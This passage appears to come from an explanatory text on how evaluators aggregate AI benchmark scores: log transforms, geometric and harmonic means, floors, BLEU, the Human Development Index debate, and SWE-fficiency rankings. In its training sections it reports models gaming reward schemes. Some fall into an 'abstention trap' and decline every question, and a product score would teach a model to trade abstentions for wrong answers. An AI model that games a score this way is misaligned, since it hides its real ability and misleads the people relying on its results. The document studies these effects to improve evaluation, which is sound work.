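Taking the logarithm of a final score doesn't change the ranking. The product in the previous section gives models A, C and B scores of 0.490, 0.321 and 0.202. Their natural logarithms are −0.71, −1.14 and −1.60, which are in the same order because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The ranking can change if an evaluator transforms one component before adding it to the others, or transforms each task's score before averaging.

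### A logarithm inside a sum

Suppose an evaluator uses the score

S = success rate − 0.1 × log₁₀(1 + n)

where n is the number of format failures per 1,000 items. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a model has no failures.

| Model | Format failures per 1,000 | Success rate | Deduction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.500 | 0.132 | 0.368 |
| B | 10 | 0.400 | 0.104 | 0.296 |
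| C | 250 | 0.450 | 0.240 | 0.210 |

Model B's 10 failures lower its score by 0.104, but an increase from 250 to 260 failures would lower C's score by only 0.0017. A model's first failure lowers its score as much as losing 30 correct answers would, while its 251st has about a sixth of the effect of losing one. Fixing a single failure therefore helps least for the model with the most failures. If half of C's failures became readable wrong answers, its score would rise by 0.030, less than a third of B's gain from the same change to all 10 of its failures.

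This pattern could suit a user who has to build a system for catching bad outputs even if there is only one, and who can then handle more with little extra work. It doesn't suit a user who loses one record per failure.

The unit of measurement also matters because of the added 1. If the evaluator enters failures as a fraction of all items, C's deduction shrinks to 0.010 and B's to 0.0004. C now ranks above B, 0.440 to 0.400, even though the results and the weight of 0.1 are the same.

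### Geometric means

The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. Averaging the logarithms of the scores and converting back gives the same number. Compared with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean favors models whose two scores are close together. The table also shows the harmonic mean, which averages reciprocals, as the F-beta score does.

| Model | First task | Second task | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
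|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For model D, a small gain on the second task offsets an equal loss on the first under the arithmetic mean, a loss 9 times as large under the geometric mean, and a loss 81 times as large under the harmonic mean.

A user with equal numbers of items from each task should prefer D, which gets 50% of them right. A user whose jobs each require success at both tasks should prefer E, which completes 20% of jobs compared with D's 9% if success at one task is independent of success at the other. The geometric mean ranks E above D, which is the right order only for the second user.

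Units don't affect a ranking by geometric mean. Multiplying every model's result on one task by 10 raises all the geometric means in the same proportion, so an evaluator can combine measures on different scales without rescaling them first. But every measure needs a meaningful zero, and the evaluator must accept that a single zero result makes a model's overall score zero.

### Floors

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so evaluators often replace zeros with a small floor, but the ranking can then depend on the floor they choose. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on one task and 0 on another, and a rival scores 0.05 on both. With a floor of 0.01, the first model's geometric mean is 0.095, above the rival's 0.05. With a floor of 0.001, it drops to 0.030, and the rival ranks higher. The two tie at a floor of about 0.0028.

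The test results may not show which floor is right. A model that answers none of 1,000 items correctly could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Some floors in that range put one model first, and others put the other model first.

### BLEU and the zero problem

BLEU, the translation metric that Banerjee and Lavie compared with METEOR, uses a geometric mean. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) measured the share of a translation's single words that also appear in human reference translations, and did the same for sequences of two, three and four words. These four precisions fall roughly exponentially as the sequences get longer, so the researchers averaged their logarithms. A 10% relative drop in any of the four then has the same effect on the score. The geometric mean also agreed slightly better with human judgments than the researchers' best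 arithmetic average did.

Precision alone would give high scores to very short translations. In one of the paper's examples, the whole translation is "of the", which has perfect precision because both words and the pair appear in a reference. BLEU therefore multiplies the geometric mean by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − r/c) when the output length c is less than the reference length r, both counted in words. For an output half the reference length, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.37.

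If any of the four precisions is zero, the score is zero. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that this is "harsh" but expected it to be extremely rare, because they pool the counts over a whole test collection. A zero precision is much more likely when scoring a single sentence. One clumsy translation in their paper shares 8 of its 14 words with the references but no sequence of three words, so it would score zero on its own. Replacing each zero count with 0.1 raises its score to 0.037, while using 0.01 raises it to only 0.012.

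Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tested seven ways of handling these zeros. For translations into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments of single sentences was 0.165 with no adjustment. Replacing zero counts with 0.1 raised it to 0.224, and the best method reached 0.236. For whole translation systems, however, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.887 for every method. They scored each system by a weighted arithmetic average of its sentence scores, in which a sentence near zero has little influence. Replacing zeros with a small floor value matters much more when the evaluator takes a geometric or harmonic mean across tasks.

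### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with a geometric mean, so a strong result on one could no longer fully make up for a weak result on another.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs this created. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra annual income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A year of life counted over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high. UNDP had also changed the minimum and maximum values used for rescaling,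 but Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean caused most of the fall in the value of a year of life.

The formula in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) shows why the values differ so much. The index still uses a geometric mean, and it takes the logarithm of income before rescaling. For a small change, and for incomes below the index's $75,000 cap, a year of life expectancy is worth

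income × ln(income ÷ 100) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

where $100 and 20 years are the minimum values on the index's scales. Benin, with an income of $3,806 per person and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, gets a value of about $339, or 8.9% of income. An arithmetic mean with the same scales would value a year at 10.2% of income in every country below the cap.

The minimum income acts much like a floor. If it were $1,000 instead of $100, a year of life in Benin would be worth only $125. The value of a year of life approaches zero as a country's income approaches the minimum.

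Zimbabwe's income was very close to the minimum in 2010. Ravallion calculated in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?* that it would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Alternatively, an income of $240 per person would have been enough.

Rodríguez, who headed research at the UNDP office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country should care more about the dimension in which it is doing worst, and that the trade-offs follow from this principle. He also objected to reading the trade-offs as the value of longevity, because the index measures what people are able to do and be.

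In a rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion agreed that the old index was wrong to let the dimensions substitute perfectly for each other, but pointed out that a different formula could have fixed this with less objectionable trade-offs. He is right that fixing it doesn't require a geometric mean. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that his preferred alternative has more sensible trade-offs, but finds that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. An evaluator therefore needs to check both the trade-offs and the rankings that a formula produces.

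### Logarithms of time

A logarithm is easier to justify for running times, which can range from a fraction of a second to many minutes. Calimeri, Ianni and Ricca (2012), in *The Third Open Answer Set Programming Competition*, describe a 2011 contest between programs that solve problems such as planning and scheduling from a set of logical rules. For most problems, half of the 100 points depended on the share of test cases solved within 600 seconds, and half on speed. A case solved in t seconds earned this fraction of its speed points:

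1 − log(t + 1) ÷ log(601)

The organizers reasoned that people notice relative changes in time more than absolute ones, so two times of the same order of magnitude seem similar. Cutting a time from 100 seconds to 10 earns another 35% of the speed points, while cutting it from 600 to 510 earns another 2.5%, although both save 90 seconds. A program that takes about 24 seconds gets half of the speed points.

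The organizers didn't apply a logarithm to the number of cases solved. Each solved case earned the same fixed reward, because they wanted a clear gap between solving a case and failing to. Speed could still change the ranking. In the track where all programs received the same problem descriptions, CMODELS earned more points than IDP for solved cases (510 to 500), but IDP was faster and finished ahead, 781 to 766.

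For problems that required the best possible solution, Calimeri and colleagues scored quality with an exponential function. A solution 1% worse than the best one found earned about 35% of the quality points. They wanted small differences to count heavily because the last small improvements usually take the most computing effort.

### Harmonic means of speedups

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmonic mean to score AI agents that try to make existing software run faster. The benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, each with an improvement written by a human expert. An agent's score on a task, called the speedup ratio, is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert makes the program 5 times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the speedup ratio is 0.24.

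The harmonic mean is a natural choice for such ratios because the reciprocal of each one is the agent's running time divided by the expert's. Suppose two programs each take an hour after the expert's changes, and the agent's versions take half an hour and two hours. The agent's versions take 2.5 hours in total and the expert's take 2, so the agent did worse overall. The speedup ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean, 1.25, would wrongly put the agent ahead, whereas their harmonic mean, 0.8, is the expert's total time divided by the agent's.

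The drawback is that one very slow program can dominate the score. Ma and colleagues try to prevent this by raising any speedup ratio below 0.001 to 0.001. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, an audit by Chen, Sun and colleagues (July 2026), shows that this floor is too low. The score is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their speedup ratios. A task where the agent matches the expert adds 1 to that sum, while a task at the floor adds 1,000. Beating the expert on a task, by any margin, can lower the sum by at most 1.

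Suppose an agent matches the expert on 99 of 100 tasks and is at the floor on the other.

| Way of averaging | Score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.990 |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.001 | 0.933 |
| Harmonic mean, floor of 0.5 | 0.990 |
| Harmonic mean, floor of 0.01 | 0.503 |
| Harmonic mean, floor of 0.001 | 0.091 |

A single task scored at the benchmark's floor lowers an agent's score from 1 to about 0.09. An agent whose programs ran at a tenth of the expert's speed on all 100 tasks would score higher, at 0.1. Even if the first agent's other 99 programs took no time to run, its score would not exceed 0.1.

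Most failed tasks have a much smaller effect than this. If an agent's changes break the software's tests, Ma and colleagues score the task as if the agent had left the program unchanged. Where the expert's speedup was 5, the ratio is 0.2, which adds 5 to the sum. A failed task reaches the floor only if the expert made the program at least 1,000 times as fast. The benchmark includes such cases, and the largest expert speedup is about 249,000.

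A few tasks still determine most of each agent's score. Chen and colleagues examined eight agents that used the same software with different models, and found that each agent's worst 10 of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of its sum of reciprocals. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for a third of the sum. If the model had matched the expert on that task alone, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.339. Each model attempted each task only once, so a luckier attempt could have produced much of that increase.

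### Rankings under other rules

Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with a floor of 0.5, chosen so that the largest penalty for a bad task, 1, would equal the limit on the gain from a good one. The last two columns of the table give the median speedup ratio and the number of tasks on which the model beat the expert. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Floor of 0.001 | Floor of 0.5 | Median ratio | Tasks better than expert |
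|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 (1) | 0.904 (3) | 0.986 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 (2) | 0.867 (5) | 0.950 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 (3) | 0.952 (1) | 1.006 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 (4) | 0.944 (2) | 1.004 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 (5) | 0.767 (7) | 0.858 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 (6) | 0.818 (6) | 0.919 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 (7) | 0.888 (4) | 0.993 | 235 |
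| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 (8) | 0.613 (8) | 0.497 | 38 |

Six of the eight models change rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs change order. Claude Opus 4.6 moves from third place to first. The official score also poorly reflects performance on a typical task. Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 98.6% of the expert's speedup on the median task, but its official score of 0.225 could be read as less than a quarter of the expert's speedup.

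The audit also compared these results with GSO, a similar benchmark that scores an agent by the share of its 102 tasks on which the agent at least matches the expert. The two official rankings of the eight models order 9 of the 28 pairs differently, and GPT-5 is second in one and seventh in the other. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule reduces the number of disagreements to 6 and raises the rank correlation from 0.452 to 0.762. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the difference, and the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

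A floor of 0.5 is arbitrary too. It gives the same score to a program that runs at half the speed of the expert's version and to one that runs at a thousandth. Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement, and they accept that an evaluator may have good reason to penalize extreme slowness heavily. If someone has to run all the programs, and each expert version takes an hour, they would wait 1,000 hours for a program that runs at a thousandth of the expert's speed. The harmonic mean is right for this user, and even a floor of 0.001 is too lenient on programs slower than that. GSO's rule is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often an agent will match an expert.

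### Which measures suit which transform

A logarithm or geometric mean makes sense when equal ratios matter equally. This is often true of running times, prices and speedups, because they are always positive, can span several orders of magnitude, and halving or doubling one usually matters about as much whether it starts large or small. A harmonic mean needs a more specific reason, such as averaging rates over equal amounts of work, where the reciprocals add up to a total time or cost.

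Success rates, abstention rates and format failure rates fit less well, because all of them can be zero. Equal ratios also don't have equal value. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate, as does going from 40% to 80%, but over 1,000 items the first adds 10 correct answers and the second adds 400.

As with a product, the result depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Going from 98% to 99% correct barely changes the logarithm of the success rate, but it halves the error rate, so it changes the logarithm of the error rate as much as going from 40% wrong to 20% wrong would.

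An evaluator who measures both success and speed can treat them differently, as the organizers of the programming contest did. For the code benchmarks, that would mean reporting the share of tasks on which an agent's changes pass the tests and averaging the speedups separately. As with missing benchmark results, the average speedup should cover only tasks that every compared agent passed.

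## When a composite hides the behaviour it summarises

Even a composite score with well-chosen weights can give the same value to models that behave very differently. This is the basis of a general argument against ranking models by a composite score alone:

1. Models with different mixes of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions can have the same score.
2. Readers need to know which mix a model has.
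3. The mixes do differ among the models being compared.
4. The ranking therefore withholds something its readers need.

### Testing the premises

Models that behave differently can have the same net score. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, model C scores 20, with 45% correct and 25% wrong. A model with 57% correct and 37% wrong also scores 20, and so does one with 20% correct and none wrong.

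Real models with nearly the same F1 can make opposite errors. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, with "unsafe" as the positive class. The published rates imply that Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini both have an F1 of about 0.70. But Llama-3.1-8B labels nearly everything unsafe and recognizes only 4% of the safe records, while o3-mini recognizes 97% of the safe records and misses about 45% of the unsafe ones.

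The second premise depends on the reader. If an error does a reader exactly as much harm as a correct answer does good, the three mixes that score 20 are equally useful, and the score alone is enough. A reader who weighs errors differently needs to see the mix, because the three would score 32.5, 38.5 and 20 with a penalty of half a point per error, and −5, −17 and 20 with a penalty of two points. The mix also matters to a team that checks every answer by hand, which would have 70 answers to check per hundred questions with the first mix, 94 with the second and 20 with the third.

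The third premise is usually true of tests of factual knowledge. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, models left between 0.9% and 75.3% of the questions unanswered. The premise is false when a test removes this variation in abstention, as Epoch AI does by instructing models to guess. When models almost never abstain, the success rate alone determines the shares of the other outcomes.

### Replies to the argument

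Every summary loses information, and a plain success rate loses a great deal. A rate of 57% doesn't show whether the other 43% were errors or abstentions. So the fact that a composite hides behaviour is no reason to prefer a success rate published alone.

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) proposes that averaging is harmless only if it keeps the distinctions that the next claim depends on. Suppose someone adds irrelevant text to 100 questions and a model's average score stays the same. Every item's score may have stayed the same, or 50 may have risen by 0.2 and 50 fallen by 0.2, and the average would be identical in both cases. Reynolds reports a published experiment of this kind in which the median change in a model's average was about 0.7 percentage points, while the median change on individual items was nearly 7 points.

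By this test, even a full table of outcome counts is sometimes too coarse, because it doesn't show which questions a model got wrong. Evaluators therefore can't be expected to publish everything, only what readers need for the decisions they are likely to make.

A second reply is that if one model is at least as good as another on every component, none of the common weighted means will rank it lower, provided the weights are positive. When the components mostly agree, the choice of formula has little effect on the ranking. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyze data from wearable devices, replaced one measure of classification performance with another. Individual scores moved by up to 8.45 points, but the best model and the top three stayed the same.

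This reply doesn't help with the pairs that are hard to rank. Among A, B and C, the model with more correct answers always has more wrong ones too, so neither model in any pair is better on every component. The reply also works only if the components include everything that matters. A beats C on all three components of the earlier weighted sum, but only because the sum leaves out wrong answers.

A third reply is that a rule fixed in advance stops developers from choosing whichever measure favors their model. That is true, but the rule can still conceal the differences readers care about. Reynolds adds that a fixed rule narrows an analyst's choices but doesn't eliminate them. Someone still has to grade borderline answers and decide whether to pool different kinds of request.

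Evaluators can reveal what a composite hides by printing its components beside it. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to abstain, ranks methods by the Reliability Score that Xu and colleagues devised, but also reports the shares of correct answers, abstentions and errors. Two older methods score 49.3 and 50.0 on one set of questions. The extra columns show that the second answered 40.6% of the questions wrongly, compared with 18.4% for the first, and got only 3.9 percentage points more of them right. Most readers would prefer the first method, despite its slightly lower score.

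This answers the argument almost completely for a reader who has the whole table. It doesn't help readers who see only the headline figure, or an automated training process, which receives only the score. The argument is therefore a reason not to publish a composite alone, but it isn't a reason to avoid computing one.

### Training and selecting models on a composite

When developers train a model to raise a score, they also train it to follow the score's trade-off rate. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. They gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. The second column gives the confidence threshold that each reward implies.

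| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The weaker model, Granite, went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining over a fairly narrow range of rewards. Always abstaining wasn't clearly the best response to the highest reward. It earns 0.30 per question, while the version of Granite trained with a reward of 0 would have earned 0.324 under the same scoring. With only about 100 test questions, that difference is negligible.

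Training on a score can also fail to produce the best result on that score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) trained versions of a small model on logic puzzles with different error penalties. The version trained without a penalty scored 0.837 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error subtracted 20 points. Most versions did best at or near the penalty they were trained on. But the version trained at a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything, which scores 0, while the version trained at 10 scored 0.559 at a penalty of 20.

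Gao and colleagues explain how a model can fall into this "abstention trap". Their training method has the model try each question several times and rewards each attempt relative to the others. Early in training, many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earns more reward than answering. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and it stops learning.

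Their alternative first encourages answering, then rewards abstention only on questions where every attempt to answer failed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The last column is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
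| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

KARL has a higher net score than the model trained on that score. It is the best of the four models when the penalty is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points per error. The model trained only for correct answers is better at lower penalties, and the model trained with fixed rewards is better at higher ones.

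These results don't favor leaving abstention out of the training target, because rewarding only correct answers eliminated it. A developer who wants a cautious model therefore has to penalize errors. The penalty has to be sensible, though. A model trained on the product of success rate, valid-format rate and the share of items not abstained on would learn to replace its abstentions with wrong answers. Watching the outcome counts during training helps catch such problems early. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and format violations separately, so they could see that a model trained with a penalty of 10 briefly abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles before recovering.

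### Pooling across languages and subjects

An overall rate can hide differences between groups of questions even if it isn't a composite. Suppose two models each take a test with 500 questions in English and 500 in Swahili.

| Model | Language | Answered | Correct | Abstention rate | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | English | 100 | 90 | 80% | 90% |
| G | Swahili | 400 | 240 | 20% | 60% |
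| G | Both | 500 | 330 | 50% | 66% |
| H | English | 400 | 340 | 20% | 85% |
| H | Swahili | 100 | 55 | 80% | 55% |
| H | Both | 500 | 395 | 50% | 79% |

Both models abstain on half of the questions overall, but G abstains mostly on English questions and H mostly on Swahili ones. G has the higher attempted accuracy in each language, yet H has the higher attempted accuracy overall because most of its answers are in English, the easier language for both. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. A model that scores higher on every component also has the higher mean, but it can still have the lower pooled rate. Averaging each model's two language rates with equal weights would put G ahead, 75% to 70%.

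Ravikumar points out that a higher abstention rate in one language is appropriate if the model is less accurate in that language, but harmful if the model declines questions there that it would answer at the same difficulty in another language. He recommends reporting attempted accuracy for each group, on items matched for difficulty. In the example, H's low attempted accuracy in Swahili suggests that caution is warranted there, while G's 90% in English suggests that it declines many questions it could answer. This evidence is indirect because attempted accuracy covers only the questions a model answered. Rerunning the declined questions with an instruction to guess would directly test whether the model could answer them.

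Pooling also affects rankings based on human votes. On Arena, a website, users compare two models' answers to a prompt and vote for one. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyzed about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic. Rankings for a single language or language family had much wider gaps between models than the global ranking. Some of this is probably noise, since a group could have as few as 50 votes, but rankings based on random groups of votes had narrower gaps than those based on language.

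Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a small set of rankings instead of one. A set "covers" a vote if at least one of its rankings predicts the vote within a given margin of error. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covers 21%. This comparison makes the set look better than it is, because a ranking with wide gaps and its reverse would together cover nearly every vote. Several rankings are useful only if readers know which one applies to them, as they would if each were for a single language.

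Averages over tasks raise the same problem. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom on its pooled positive measures but first on those for creativity support. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), which examines a leaderboard for models that predict from tables of data, found that a model could top several of the overall measures without being the best on any single dataset. That model may still be the right choice for a user who needs one model for many tasks, but the results for a specific task are more useful to someone who only has that task.

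### Five tests of a composite

Before publishing a composite, evaluators can first check whether readers can recover the outcome counts from the published figures. Because there are four outcomes, three independent figures are enough if the test size is known. Model B's F1 of 53.3% and success rate of 40% imply that it attempted about 500 of the 1,000 items and got about 100 wrong. Readers also need the format failure rate of 1% to divide the other 500 between abstentions and format failures. They couldn't work out any of these counts from the weighted sum of 0.540 alone.

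Next, the evaluator can recompute the ranking with other plausible penalties. The order B, C, A holds at every error penalty above a third of a point, so a reader who would set that penalty between half a point and three points can rely on it. The ranking also depends on the penalty for a format failure. With an error penalty of 1, C stays ahead of A until the format-failure penalty exceeds about 0.78 points. Mohamadi and colleagues set the format-failure penalty to half the error penalty in training, and the order is unchanged at that setting.

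The third test is to make a system's results clearly worse and check whether the score falls. In the next table, 100 of B's abstentions become wrong answers. For the fourth test, the last column shows what a system that always abstains would score.

| Score | B | B with 100 more errors | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Net score, penalty of 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 |
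| F1 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.540 | 0.560 | 0.200 |
| Product | 0.202 | 0.242 | 0 |

The weighted sum and the product both increase with the extra errors, so they fail the third test. The success rate doesn't change. The weighted sum also gives 0.2 to a system that does nothing, and would give 0.4 to a program that gave the same wrong answer to every question.

The right do-nothing system depends on the benchmark. On R-Judge, a program that calls every record unsafe has an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Yet Wang and colleagues found that all five models could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent, while the program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe records, is only 0.5. The same problem can occur without a composite. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service tasks, and in some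 of them the correct result is to leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counted 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4%, in which the database should stay unchanged. Publishing the do-nothing score lets readers judge how much of a model's result reflects real work.

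The last check is whether the gaps between models exceed sampling error. The evaluator repeatedly draws 1,000 items at random from the test, with replacement, and recomputes each model's score on them. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps forms an interval. If the models' outcomes on an item are unrelated, B's 0.4-point lead over C on F1 has an interval from about −4 to 5, and even B's 2.8-point lead over A is within the margin of error. The net score, which subtracts one point per error, does separate B from C on these results, with a lead of 10 points and an interval of about 4 to 16.

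Real models tend to do worse on the same questions, which usually narrows these intervals, so the evaluator should score both models on the same resampled items. When a test groups its items into scenarios, resampling whole scenarios is safer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass rates can simply be averaged from one level to the next, but that uncertainty takes more care, especially with few items.

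Few benchmarks have applied this last test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may differ.

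### What to publish

The review by Bean and colleagues is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. They recommend measuring the parts of a broad ability separately, checking how much format requirements affect the results, validating the programs that extract answers, and analyzing the errors models make. They also accept that a composite of several measures of one concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

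Outcome counts are the most useful addition to a leaderboard, because readers can use them to compute a net score or an F-score themselves. Ravikumar would also report scores across a range of thresholds, and abstention rates with attempted accuracy for each subject or group. He suggests introducing these as side measures first, and making them primary only after they prove to change rankings in ways that matter. Other behaviour can be reported without affecting the ranking. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on long AI research tasks, reports how they search for solutions but doesn't turn these diagnostics into another capability score.

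Evaluators should also state how they combine the measures. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation results go out of date, recommends choosing openly from a range of rules that runs from the minimum of the measures, through the mean, to the maximum. The minimum is the most cautious of these rules. When the measures are the success rate, the share of valid outputs and the share of outputs that are not abstentions, the minimum always equals the success rate, because every correct answer is also valid and not an abstention.

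A plot of correct answers against errors shows which models are non-dominated, meaning that no other model does at least as well on both measures and better on one. A, B and C are all non-dominated. Of the four SimpleQA Verified models compared earlier, only Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are non-dominated, because Claude Opus 4 got more answers right and fewer wrong than each of the other two. Such a plot narrows the choice without requiring a decision about how heavily to penalise errors, but it doesn't show which of the remaining models is best. Gao and colleagues draw lines of equal composite score on their plot, so readers can see which trade-offs the score implies.

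*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) pairs each model with a program that predicts which questions the model will get right. It then reports the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors among them below 5%, 10% or 20%. Ranking models only by the quality of these predictions would give first place to one that always fails, because its failures are perfectly predictable.

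Model B answers half of the questions, and 20% of those answers are wrong. If A's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, A could keep its 500 correct answers and 125 of its errors, answering 62.5% of the questions at the same error rate. An evaluator can't tell from the outcome counts how close A would come to that, and has to record a confidence estimate for every item to find out.
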